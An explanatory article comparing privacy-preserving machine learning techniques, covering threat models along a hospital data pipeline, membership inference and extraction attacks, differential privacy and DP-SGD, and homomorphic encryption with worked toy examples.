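# Privacy-preserving machine learning: encryption, differential privacy and other techniques compared by what they protect

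## What can leak in machine learning, and to whom

Machine learning makes predictions by fitting a statistical model to past examples. The examples are often records about people, such as medical histories, purchases or messages. Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques that let organisations train and use such models while limiting what anyone can find out about the people in the records. Some are forms of encryption that allow calculation on data nobody can read. Others add statistical noise to a result, run the calculation inside a sealed part of a processor, keep the raw data on people's own phones, or alter the data and remove some of it beforehand.

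These techniques protect different information from different parties. A hospital that uses one to keep its records from a cloud company may not have limited what a stranger can learn from the finished model. El Mestari, Lenzini and Demirci (2024) argue in *Preserving data privacy in machine learning systems* that a technique's protection depends on the phase of processing, each party's role and where the system runs. So it helps to follow the data from start to finish before looking at any technique.

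### The route from patient to prediction

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys how machine-learning techniques relate to the legal duty to use no more data than necessary. It uses the example of a hospital that wants a model to predict how likely each patient is to develop a certain disease. The hospital is the collector, the organisation that gathers data from people, in this case through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices. It lacks the resources to train a model, so it pays a cloud company to train and run one. The cloud company is the server, the party that trains or runs the model. If the hospital had its own data centre, it would be both collector and server, and its patients would have one fewer party to trust with their data.

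Staab and colleagues place six "adversaries" along this route. An adversary in this sense is anyone who can see the data at a given point, such as an intruder, an eavesdropper on the network, or the hospital itself if the patients do not trust it.

Data can first leak during collection, when the hospital receives patients' survey answers and device readings. The adversary at this stage, T-Collect (T for training), sees all the raw data. Patients can limit what it learns only by changing the data before sending them, for instance by leaving a question blank or adding random noise to a number.

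The hospital then preprocesses the records by merging some measurements, dropping others and removing names and other direct identifiers. T-Preprocess sees the records in this state, before training begins. For example, an engineer at the cloud company who can open the training files sees no names, but she does see each patient's age, laboratory values and diagnoses. The hospital may also keep a copy, perhaps to improve the model later. A-Store is anyone who gets into that storage, even years afterwards.

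Training turns the records into a model, which is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. A-Model is anyone with access to the model at any time after training. This adversary cannot read the records and must rely on whatever traces training left in the parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters. In the hospital's arrangement, the cloud company holds the parameters, and patients get answers only through the hospital.

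The final stage is inference, when the model is put to use. The hospital sends a new patient's measurements to the cloud and gets back a risk score. I-Collect sees her measurements as she submits them, and I-Preprocess sees them after the hospital has prepared them, just before they go to the cloud. Her data may never have been in the training set, so techniques that cover only training, such as federated learning, don't protect it.

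Ordinary encryption can protect the hospital's records while they travel and while they sit on a disk, but El Mestari and colleagues point out that the computing party usually has to decrypt them before it can process them. The company's own staff, and anyone who breaks into its machines, can then read the records.

The adversary's position also indicates how much trust a defence requires. Staab and colleagues note that a defence against T-Collect will in many cases also protect against later adversaries, especially if the full data never leave the patient. Encryption is an exception. A defence designed for A-Model assumes that everyone earlier in the chain can be trusted.

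### The attacks

Anyone who holds the raw records can read private information directly, but someone who holds only summaries, a model or records with the names removed has to work it out. Researchers have named the main ways of doing this.

Re-identification means linking an unnamed record to the person it describes, usually by matching it against another source. Date of birth, postcode and gender are each fairly harmless alone, but together they may fit only one person. The engineer with the unnamed records could try to match them against any outside list that includes names and the same three facts.

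Reconstruction means recovering original data from data derived from it. An attacker may try to recover an exact age from an age band, or individual records from published totals.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. In the simplest version, described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the attacker runs the record through the model and concludes that it was in the training set if the error is below the average for training examples. This relies on models tending to make smaller errors on examples they were fitted to. The attacker must already have the record, or something close to it, and learns only whether it was in the training data, but membership itself can be sensitive. El Mestari and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting diabetes, where membership can suggest that the person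 has diabetes, though such a model also needs healthy examples. NIST gives a clearer example, a study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part implies the diagnosis.

Data extraction recovers whole training records from the model. An attacker might give a model the beginning of a patient's history and let it generate the rest, hoping that it memorized that history during training. Two related attacks recover less. Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about someone when the attacker already knows others. Model inversion produces a typical example of a category, which is serious in face recognition, where a category may be one person's face.

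A correct guess about a patient does not prove that the model leaked anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with tuberculosis. A good model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not suggest it for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data, since that would disclose the diagnosis. An outsider who sees only one answer may be unable to tell whether the model inferred it from symptoms or memorized it. Models also vary in how often they disclose anything. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found no reliable disclosure about individuals in a model trained on 228,508 patients, but near-perfect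 recovery of planted labels from one they had deliberately overfitted to 1,000.

### Input privacy and output privacy

Most leaks in machine learning are failures of input privacy or output privacy. A computation has input privacy if the party that runs it does not learn the data that go into it. It has output privacy if its result, such as a trained model, reveals little about any one person in the data.

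The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a strict test for input privacy in *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*, its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). The party processing the data must be unable to see the inputs or any intermediate values, or to work out the inputs from side effects such as the timing of queries or the power a machine draws. Terms vary between authors. El Mestari and colleagues use "confidentiality" for what a party can learn from the raw data and "privacy" for what it can learn from statistics or a model.

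Either property can hold without the other, and the hospital can end up in both situations.

Suppose the hospital encrypts its records with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation on data without decrypting them. The cloud company trains the model without ever reading the records, so input privacy towards the cloud is complete. The hospital then decrypts the finished model and lets other clinics query it. Staab and colleagues observe that, under ideal conditions, this model is identical to one trained on the readable records, so the encryption gives no protection against A-Model. An employee at another clinic who already has a man's blood results can test whether he was in the training data just as well as if the hospital had encrypted nothing. If the hospital is a cancer centre, finding that he was in the data suggests that he has been treated for cancer.

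The same gap exists in secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes MPC as guaranteeing that nobody learns anything beyond the output. Here the output is the model, and that guarantee does not cover what the model reveals. Attackers have already extracted training data from unguarded models.

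Now suppose the hospital sends the cloud company readable records, and the company trains the model with differential privacy (DP), which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis. If the limit is strict enough, a stranger who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether any particular patient was in the data. But the company's staff could read every record, and so could a thief who copied the training files. Of the six adversaries, this arrangement protects only against A-Model.

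A hospital that wants both properties therefore usually has to combine techniques, which the ICO advises organisations to consider where their purpose allows it.

### Whether the hospital should have the data at all

The hospital could manage both and still collect data it doesn't need. Suppose it asks each patient about religion, employment history and family income, encrypts the answers so that the cloud never reads them, and trains a model that doesn't reveal any patient's information. If age and a few blood values would have predicted the disease just as well, the hospital didn't need those answers.

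This question of necessity underlies data minimisation, the legal duty to process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. It applies both to the facts recorded for each patient and to the number of patients. The answer depends on the purpose. In an example from the ICO, a hospital has to use real health information to treat its patients, because artificial records would lead to wrong decisions, but it can generate synthetic data for researchers studying regional COVID-19 trends.

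The ICO accepts that privacy techniques can help an organisation comply with data minimisation, partly by reducing the number of parties with access to the data. But it warns against treating them as a "silver bullet", since the processing must still be lawful, fair and transparent. An organisation that encrypts people's answers to a question about religion still needs a reason to ask it.

### Who the attacker is, and what a guarantee rests on

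Whether a system protects records from a cloud company depends on how badly the company might behave. Cryptographers usually distinguish two cases. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025), which describes a system for analysing private data under MPC, defines them in the standard way. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees, for instance by inspecting messages and memory accesses. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way to break privacy or falsify the result.

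An honest-but-curious cloud company trains the model as agreed but studies everything that passes through its machines. A malicious one might alter the computation so that the hospital's next message reveals more than it should. Participants can be malicious too. El Mestari and colleagues describe attacks on joint training in which one participant submits false parameters to make another reveal more of its data in later contributions. The honest-but-curious assumption seems reasonable for a company with a contract and a reputation to protect, but less so once an intruder controls its computers. Protection against malicious parties tends to require more elaborate protocols. In ORQ, the two honest-but-curious protocols run on two and three servers, while the malicious-secure protocol uses four and halts if an honest server detects cheating.

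Guarantees also differ in what has to be true for them to hold.

Some protections rest on mathematics. With fully homomorphic encryption, the cloud company holds only encrypted data, and reading it would require breaking a scheme based on problems with no known efficient solution. The bound in differential privacy is a theorem that holds whatever else the attacker knows. But someone must add the noise correctly, and if the cloud company does this while holding readable records, the patients must also rely on its conduct.

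MPC protects data only if the parties don't collude. The hospital splits every record into random-looking shares and sends them to servers run by different operators. One share is meaningless on its own, but operators who pool enough shares can reconstruct the record. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) treats the need to trust that parties won't collude as a main difference between MPC and FHE.

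Trust can also rest on hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. With a TEE, the hospital doesn't have to trust the cloud company's staff as much, but it does have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Current systems make this trade-off. The one in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), for example, runs federated learning on isolation features in AMD and Intel processors. According to Baum and Buxbaum, TEEs have the lowest overhead and the greatest risks, FHE is orders of magnitude slower, and MPC falls in between.

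Some privacy guarantees depend on someone keeping a promise. A United Nations guide to privacy-enhancing technologies for official statistics (2023) lists a trusted third party as one of three popular ways to achieve input privacy. The third party receives the sensitive data, does the calculation and abides by a contract. The guide does not consider this option further, because the law forbids most national statistical offices to share sensitive data with any third party. Elsewhere the arrangement remains common, and it relies on contracts, monitoring and audits.

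### The families of techniques

FHE, MPC and TEEs hide the records from whoever does the computing, but they don't reduce what the resulting model reveals about those records. Central DP limits what the model reveals about any one patient, but the party that trains the model still sees every record.

Federated learning keeps raw records on patients' devices or at each participating hospital and sends only model updates to the server. The ICO does not credit it with providing input privacy or output privacy by itself. An update can contain enough information for its recipient to recover full training examples, so engineers often add secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of many updates to the server.

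Anonymisation and synthetic data change the records before the hospital passes them on. This limits what the cloud company or an outside researcher receives, but the hospital still holds the originals. Other methods select fewer facts or fewer patients. These can reduce the data the hospital itself holds, although many of them need a full dataset first to work out which data are unnecessary.

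## Limiting what a model reveals about one person: differential privacy

Membership inference and data extraction both exploit the traces that individual records leave in a model. Differential privacy limits how strong those traces can be.

### How much models memorise

Most recent evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. The attacker trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and records each model's error on that text, then checks which group the target model's error resembles.

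Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on web pages, the largest with a billion parameters. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When a model had the usual amount of data for its size and saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made the attack stronger. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Even when the attack beat guessing on average, many of its verdicts on single texts were no more reliable than a coin flip, because they changed with the random order of training.

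In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned each text into multiple-choice questions and report a much higher average AUC of 0.873 across six models, including GPT-4o. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different models and data. Hayes and colleagues also warn that some earlier high scores came from tests in which the texts outside the training set were newer than those in it. An attack can detect that difference even if the model has memorised nothing.

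Extraction varies even more from one text to another. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, counting anything above 0.1% as a success. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the book collection it was trained on, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Books published after the model's training gave no successes apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which suggests that the method was detecting memorisation rather than lucky guesses. *Extracting books from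 production language models* (2026) describes recovering full books from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A low average therefore offers little reassurance to a patient whose record is the exception. Medical notes may be especially exposed, because doctors often copy text from one note into the next and models memorise repeated text more readily. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices, then tested what attackers with different amounts of knowledge could recover.

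An attacker who knew only a patient's age, sex, job and family situation did little better than chance at recovering sensitive diagnoses. But when the attacker had the details in an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), almost 96% of the notes the model generated included a run of at least 30 tokens from the patient's real notes. The AUC for recovering a diagnosis was then 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. For similar patients outside the training data, these scores were about 0.3 lower, so most of the leak came from memorisation.

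This was a severe test because the researchers left names in the notes, went through them three times, and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. About 36% of the copied tokens came from standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings. But the result shows that an attacker can extract parts of someone's medical record without already having some of it.

A hospital could run such attacks on its own model before releasing it, but a model that passes one test may fail another. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Testing also can't rule out attacks that haven't been invented yet.

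### The definition

Differential privacy restricts the training procedure, so its limit on what a model reveals about one person holds against every attack, known or unknown. It compares two datasets that are identical except that only one contains a particular patient's record. If training on either dataset is about equally likely to produce any given model, an attacker who studies the model can't learn much about whether the patient's record was in the data. This requires some randomness in training.

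Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr is a probability over the randomness in training, and M(D) is the model trained on D. S can be any outcome an attacker might look for, such as "the model gives this patient a risk above 90%". One record can make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely, where ε is the privacy budget and e is about 2.718. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and at ε = 1 it can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. D and D′ can swap places, so the same factor also limits how much less likely a record can make an outcome.

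The last symbol, δ, is an allowance for outcomes that break the ε limit, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, but with 100,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 100,000, it would expose one patient on average. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

A survey method from 1965 shows how noise produces such a guarantee. Each person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second coin decide. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, three times the probability for someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single response proves what that person's true answer is, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is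 yes.

Under pure differential privacy, the model can raise the odds an attacker assigns to a patient being in the data by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so the model can raise them to at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε/(1+e^ε). The table also covers an attacker who starts at 1%.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can grow | Highest certainty from a 50% start | Highest certainty from a 1% start |
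|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall well short of them. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose that an organisation work backwards, first deciding what odds it will let an attacker reach and then converting them into ε. A hospital that wants to stop an attacker from going from 50% certainty to more than 60% would need an ε of about 0.4.

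Two further properties make the definition practical. The first is robustness to post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to the model afterwards can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the original data. The second is composition. If a hospital releases two results from the same records, each with ε = 1, the two together have an ε of at most 2. The hospital can therefore track how much the privacy guarantee weakens as it releases more results.

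### Training with noise

In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's errors on them, and calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to the parameters that would reduce those errors. It adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch. The record of a patient with a very unusual history can produce a large gradient and have a detectable effect on the model.

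The standard private version, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes this in four ways.

1. It picks each batch at random, with every record having the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for every example, where ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is. No record can now move the model by more than C in one step.
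4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size. The noise is large enough to hide whether any single record contributed.

In symbols, with gᵢ for the gradient of example i, B for the batch size and σ for the noise multiplier, the update is

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC]

Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and a large model may need 100,000 steps. Adding up the ε values of all the steps would give a total too high to be useful. Engineers instead use a program called a privacy accountant, which calculates a much tighter total from the exact distribution of the noise. It also adjusts for the fact that any given record is absent from most batches. This adjustment is valid only if the batches are random, so a shortcut in the data pipeline can invalidate the stated ε.

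The formula also explains why private training needs so much data and computing power. The noise stays the same whatever the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the noise's effect on the average. This need for more records is in tension with data minimisation.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, one trusted party holds the real data and adds noise to what it releases. DP-SGD usually works this way: the server sees every record and every gradient, and the guarantee limits only what people who see the finished model can learn. In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own data before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey. Nobody else holds the true value, so this also protects patients from the hospital that collects their answers.

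Local protection reduces accuracy far more than adding noise centrally. If 10,000 patients use the coin-flip method to report whether they have a condition, the hospital's estimate of the total will typically be off by about 87 people. If the hospital instead collected the true answers and added noise once to the total, with the same ε of 1.1, the typical error would be just over one person.

The choice also changes the reported privacy budget. In joint training with n participants who each add noise, Cyffers calculates that a local ε corresponds to a central one of roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 participants, the same noise can be reported as a local ε of 10 or a central ε of 0.1. The smaller number looks much better, but it holds only if the server is trustworthy. Federated learning can narrow this gap by adding the noise under secure aggregation.

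### What it costs now

The clearest test of how much performance a model loses to differential privacy is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or a few pages of text. They compared the model with Google's similarly sized Gemma 3, trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

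| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now gives about the quality that ordinary training gave five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe. In return, the model showed no memorisation in their test. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they tested did so for some samples.

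Planning such a run is difficult because the best settings differ from those of ordinary training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived formulas relating a model's quality to its computing power and privacy budget. The VaultGemma team adapted them to predict the model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, and came within 1% of the real value. They used batches of about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 of Google's own chips, and kept the sequences short to make such large batches practical.

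Benchmark scores may understate how much accuracy a model loses to differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. They also fine-tuned (further trained) an older model on articles about AI products too recent to be in its original training data. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. After fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning.

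When a model trained with differential privacy misses a rare fact, it writes something false instead of leaving a gap. Missing rare facts is expected, since differential privacy should hide a fact that appears in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also taught a small model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data, but at ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and larger batches might soften the effect. A hospital that wants a model to write discharge summaries would still need to account for the risk of false statements.

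### How large ε can be

Many organisations avoid these losses by choosing a larger ε, and researchers disagree about what the guarantee is then worth. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, note that the inventors of differential privacy regarded values up to about 1 as safe, while some real systems have used more than 50. They argue that the guarantee is meaningless at that level and that the organisation has to test for leaks, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors, seems to agree at least in part. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes her and her co-authors as writing that reasoning about what the guarantee means "becomes unsound when ε is large".

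Cyffers replies that the definition describes the worst case, which can look much more alarming than the typical one. A survey might ask people for their favourite emoji out of 3,790, with each report true 75% of the time, as in the coin-flip survey, and otherwise a random wrong emoji. ε would then rise from 1.1 to about 9.3 because there are so many possible answers.

The protection in this example works only against an attacker who starts with no idea of the answer. An attacker who has already narrowed it down to two emojis, and then sees one of them reported, can be almost certain that it is the true one. A large ε is therefore least reassuring against membership inference, which has only two possible answers, and more reassuring against an attacker trying to reconstruct a whole record with no prior knowledge.

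Real attackers also tend to know less than the theory assumes. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that an ε above 7 allows, in theory, a membership attack that succeeds more than 99% of the time, yet can still be enough to stop existing attacks. The paper follows a Google scheme that treats values up to 1 as strong protection and values up to 10 as a practical compromise. This is a reasonable case for using noise even when ε is large, but it rests on experiments with today's attacks. Chen and colleagues also found that defences based on differential privacy weakened their attack without eliminating the risk. A hospital that chooses ε = 8 should therefore test its model much as it would without a guarantee.

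Cyffers's best argument is that alternatives to differential privacy aren't safer just because they have no ε that could look alarming, and that few of them stay reliable when an organisation releases several results about the same people.

### What the number covers

How much protection a given ε provides depends on the unit it applies to. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls this the privacy unit, and it may be a person, a single record or a piece of text. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had about 14 notes each. If a hospital trained on those notes with ε = 1 for each note, the limit for a patient with 14 notes could be as weak as ε = 14, which would allow an attacker's certainty to rise from 50% to nearly 100%.

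VaultGemma has the same weakness. Its training data could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A person whose details fill one sequence that appears seven times would have an ε of up to 14, not 2. Protecting whole people requires limiting each person's total contribution, which reduces accuracy more when some people contribute a lot.

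The period an ε covers also matters. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised an ε of 1 when it first used differential privacy, but its system allowed 16 per day, which could add up to 112 in a week under simple composition. Some researchers also report a small ε that covers only one column of the data. For instance, in a model that predicts severe disease from health records, the ε might cover the diagnosis but none of the measurements used to predict it.

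NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help buyers recognise overstated privacy claims. It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. In one example, a software vendor promises that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. Differential privacy can't support that promise, because at any ε above zero it makes disclosure less likely without ruling it out. A buyer would do better to ask for ε and δ, the privacy unit, the period the budget covers, and who sees the data before noise is added. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) would put several of these facts on a standard label.

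### Public data that may be private

Most developers who use differential privacy start with a model already trained on public web pages without any noise, and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on sensitive records. *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* argues for this approach because public text is easy to get and a model that already knows the language has much less to learn from the private data. Models trained entirely with differential privacy can be much less accurate than ordinary ones. Cyffers reports that an image classifier trained this way at ε = 8 reached 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, where the best ordinary models reach about 90%.

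Tramer, Kamath and Carlini (2024), in *Position*, question whether a model trained on web data and then fine-tuned with differential privacy should be called private. Web pages contain personal information, and the people who posted it did not necessarily agree to have a model memorise it. Cyffers gives the example of contact details in a patent, which are public, though their owner may still object if a language model includes them in a targeted advertisement. The stated ε covers only the fine-tuning records, not what the model learned from the web data. If a patient's story is in both datasets, she is less protected than ε indicates.

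Tramer and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests show how well the approach would work on sensitive data. In many experiments, as Cyffers points out, the "private" images closely resemble the public ones, so the model hardly needs the private data. Hospital scans look much less like images on the web. Many large pretrained models are also too big for users to run on their own machines, so users must send their data to another company, which can create a new privacy risk.

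VaultGemma is one answer to these objections because its guarantee also covers the web data, but it has the losses described above. For a hospital, fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy is likely to remain more useful. This can protect the patients whose records are used, but the hospital would be wrong to present the guarantee as covering everyone whose data trained the model.

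### What differential privacy leaves exposed

Central differential privacy leaves every record readable to whoever does the training, and neither the central nor the local form stops someone from using a model to infer true things about people. If a study finds that a certain medicine is mostly prescribed for bipolar disorder, anyone who knows that a man takes it can guess his diagnosis, whether or not he was in the study. Ronaghi and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Given a patient's public details, name and some of their medicines, the model recovered diagnoses slightly better than chance, and did nearly as well for patients outside the training data. Differential privacy allows such inferences by design, because the purpose of the analysis is to learn general facts about groups. It guarantees only that a person will be little worse off for having taken part.

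Some models are built to reveal something private. An advertiser may want to predict which users will click on an advert, or an employer may want to predict which workers have a mental illness. Cyffers argues that differential privacy can't solve this privacy problem, because a more accurate model discloses more.

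## Computing on data that stay encrypted: homomorphic encryption

Unlike central differential privacy, homomorphic encryption hides records from the party that does the computing. A hospital can encrypt a patient's record, send it to a cloud company and get back an encrypted prediction that only the hospital can decrypt. The company does all the calculation without learning the record, the intermediate results or the prediction.

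Homomorphic encryption keeps enough arithmetic structure that the sum of two encrypted numbers decrypts to the sum of the originals. With ordinary encryption, the result would be nonsense. A fully homomorphic scheme allows both addition and multiplication any number of times, which is enough to build any computation.

### A scheme small enough to work by hand

Most current schemes hide a message behind a multiple of a secret key plus a small random error. In this toy version all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits of every result. The hospital's secret key s is 7. To encrypt a digit m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small error e, and calculates

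b = a·s + 100m + e (mod 1000)

The ciphertext, or encrypted message, is the pair (a, b).

To encrypt 2, the hospital picks a = 31 and e = 1, gets 217 + 200 + 1 = 418 and sends (31, 418). To encrypt 3, it picks a = 55 and e = −2, gets 385 + 300 − 2 = 683 and sends (55, 683). The cloud company adds the pairs. The first parts give 86, and the second parts give 1,101, which becomes 101. The company returns (86, 101).

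The hospital then subtracts a·s, which is 86 × 7 = 602, from 101 to get −501, or 499 modulo 1,000. The nearest hundred is 500, so the answer is 5. The company has added 2 and 3 without seeing either number or their sum.

The error protects the key. Without it, the first ciphertext would be (31, 417), and anyone who knew it stood for 2 could subtract 200 and solve 31·s = 217. The toy key is also so short that an attacker could try all 1,000 possibilities. Real schemes use much larger objects. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for running encrypted models, uses polynomials with about 65,000 coefficients in place of single numbers, and its modulus is up to 1,446 bits long, whereas the toy modulus is just the number 1,000. Finding the key then means solving a huge set of slightly wrong equations, a problem called learning with errors, for which nobody knows an efficient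 method.

### Noise and bootstrapping

The error in the sum above was 1 − 2 = −1, which rounding removed. But errors, which cryptographers call noise, build up. If the company added 26 ciphertexts with an error of −2 each, the total error would be −52, and the answer would round to the wrong digit.

Multiplication increases the noise more than addition does. Multiplying 100m₁ + e₁ by 100m₂ + e₂ and scaling the result back down by 100 gives 100m₁m₂ plus an error of about m₁e₂ + m₂e₁. Each error is multiplied by the other message, and the next multiplication enlarges the error again. The product also contains a term in s², so it no longer fits the form (a, b). To restore that form, the company uses an evaluation key, which is encrypted information about the secret key that the hospital supplies in advance. The company cannot use the evaluation key to decrypt the data.

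Real schemes limit the noise by starting with a very large modulus and reducing it after each multiplication. The number of reductions left is the ciphertext's level. At level zero, the company can't multiply any further. A language model needs far more multiplications in a row than any practical modulus allows.

Bootstrapping lets the company keep multiplying. Only the hospital can decrypt, but decryption is itself a calculation, so the company can do it under encryption if the hospital provides an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message at a higher level, without revealing the message to the company.

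This takes a lot of computation because decrypting under encryption also requires many multiplications. In Cerium, one bootstrap uses 33 levels and leaves 18 for the model. Each bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on one B200, a recent Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). Processing a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, requires 5,890 bootstraps. At that speed, bootstrapping would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues report for the whole prompt on one B200.

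### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

Most encrypted machine learning uses CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works on approximate decimal numbers and treats the noise as rounding error, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small inaccuracies. With the polynomials described above, one CKKS ciphertext can hold about 32,000 numbers in separate positions called slots.

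The company can do three things with packed ciphertexts: add two of them slot by slot, multiply two of them slot by slot, or rotate one, which shifts every number by the same number of places. It cannot extract a single number, so even adding up the contents of one ciphertext takes a series of rotations and additions. Suppose the slots hold 3, 1, 4, 2. Rotating by one place gives 1, 4, 2, 3, and adding this to the original gives 4, 5, 6, 5. Rotating that result by two places and adding again gives 10 in every slot.

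Neural networks consist largely of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, and programmers usually rearrange this around the table's diagonals. Take a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and an encrypted list (5, 6). The main diagonal is (1, 4), and multiplying it by the list slot by slot gives (5, 24). The other diagonal is (2, 3), and multiplying it by the rotated list (6, 5) gives (12, 15). Their sum is (17, 39), which is the right answer. In general, for a table A with D rows and columns,

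Ax = Σ (diagonal k of A) × (x rotated by k places), for k from 0 to D − 1

Packing, the choice of which number goes into which slot, greatly affects speed. If one step leaves its results in an order that the next step can't use, the company must use rotations and multiplications to move them. Slots can also go to waste. Llama 3 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, which fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text under encryption, fills the empty slots with interleaved copies of the same numbers so that one multiplication replaces several. It needs about a seventh as many rotations as an adapted version of an earlier method.

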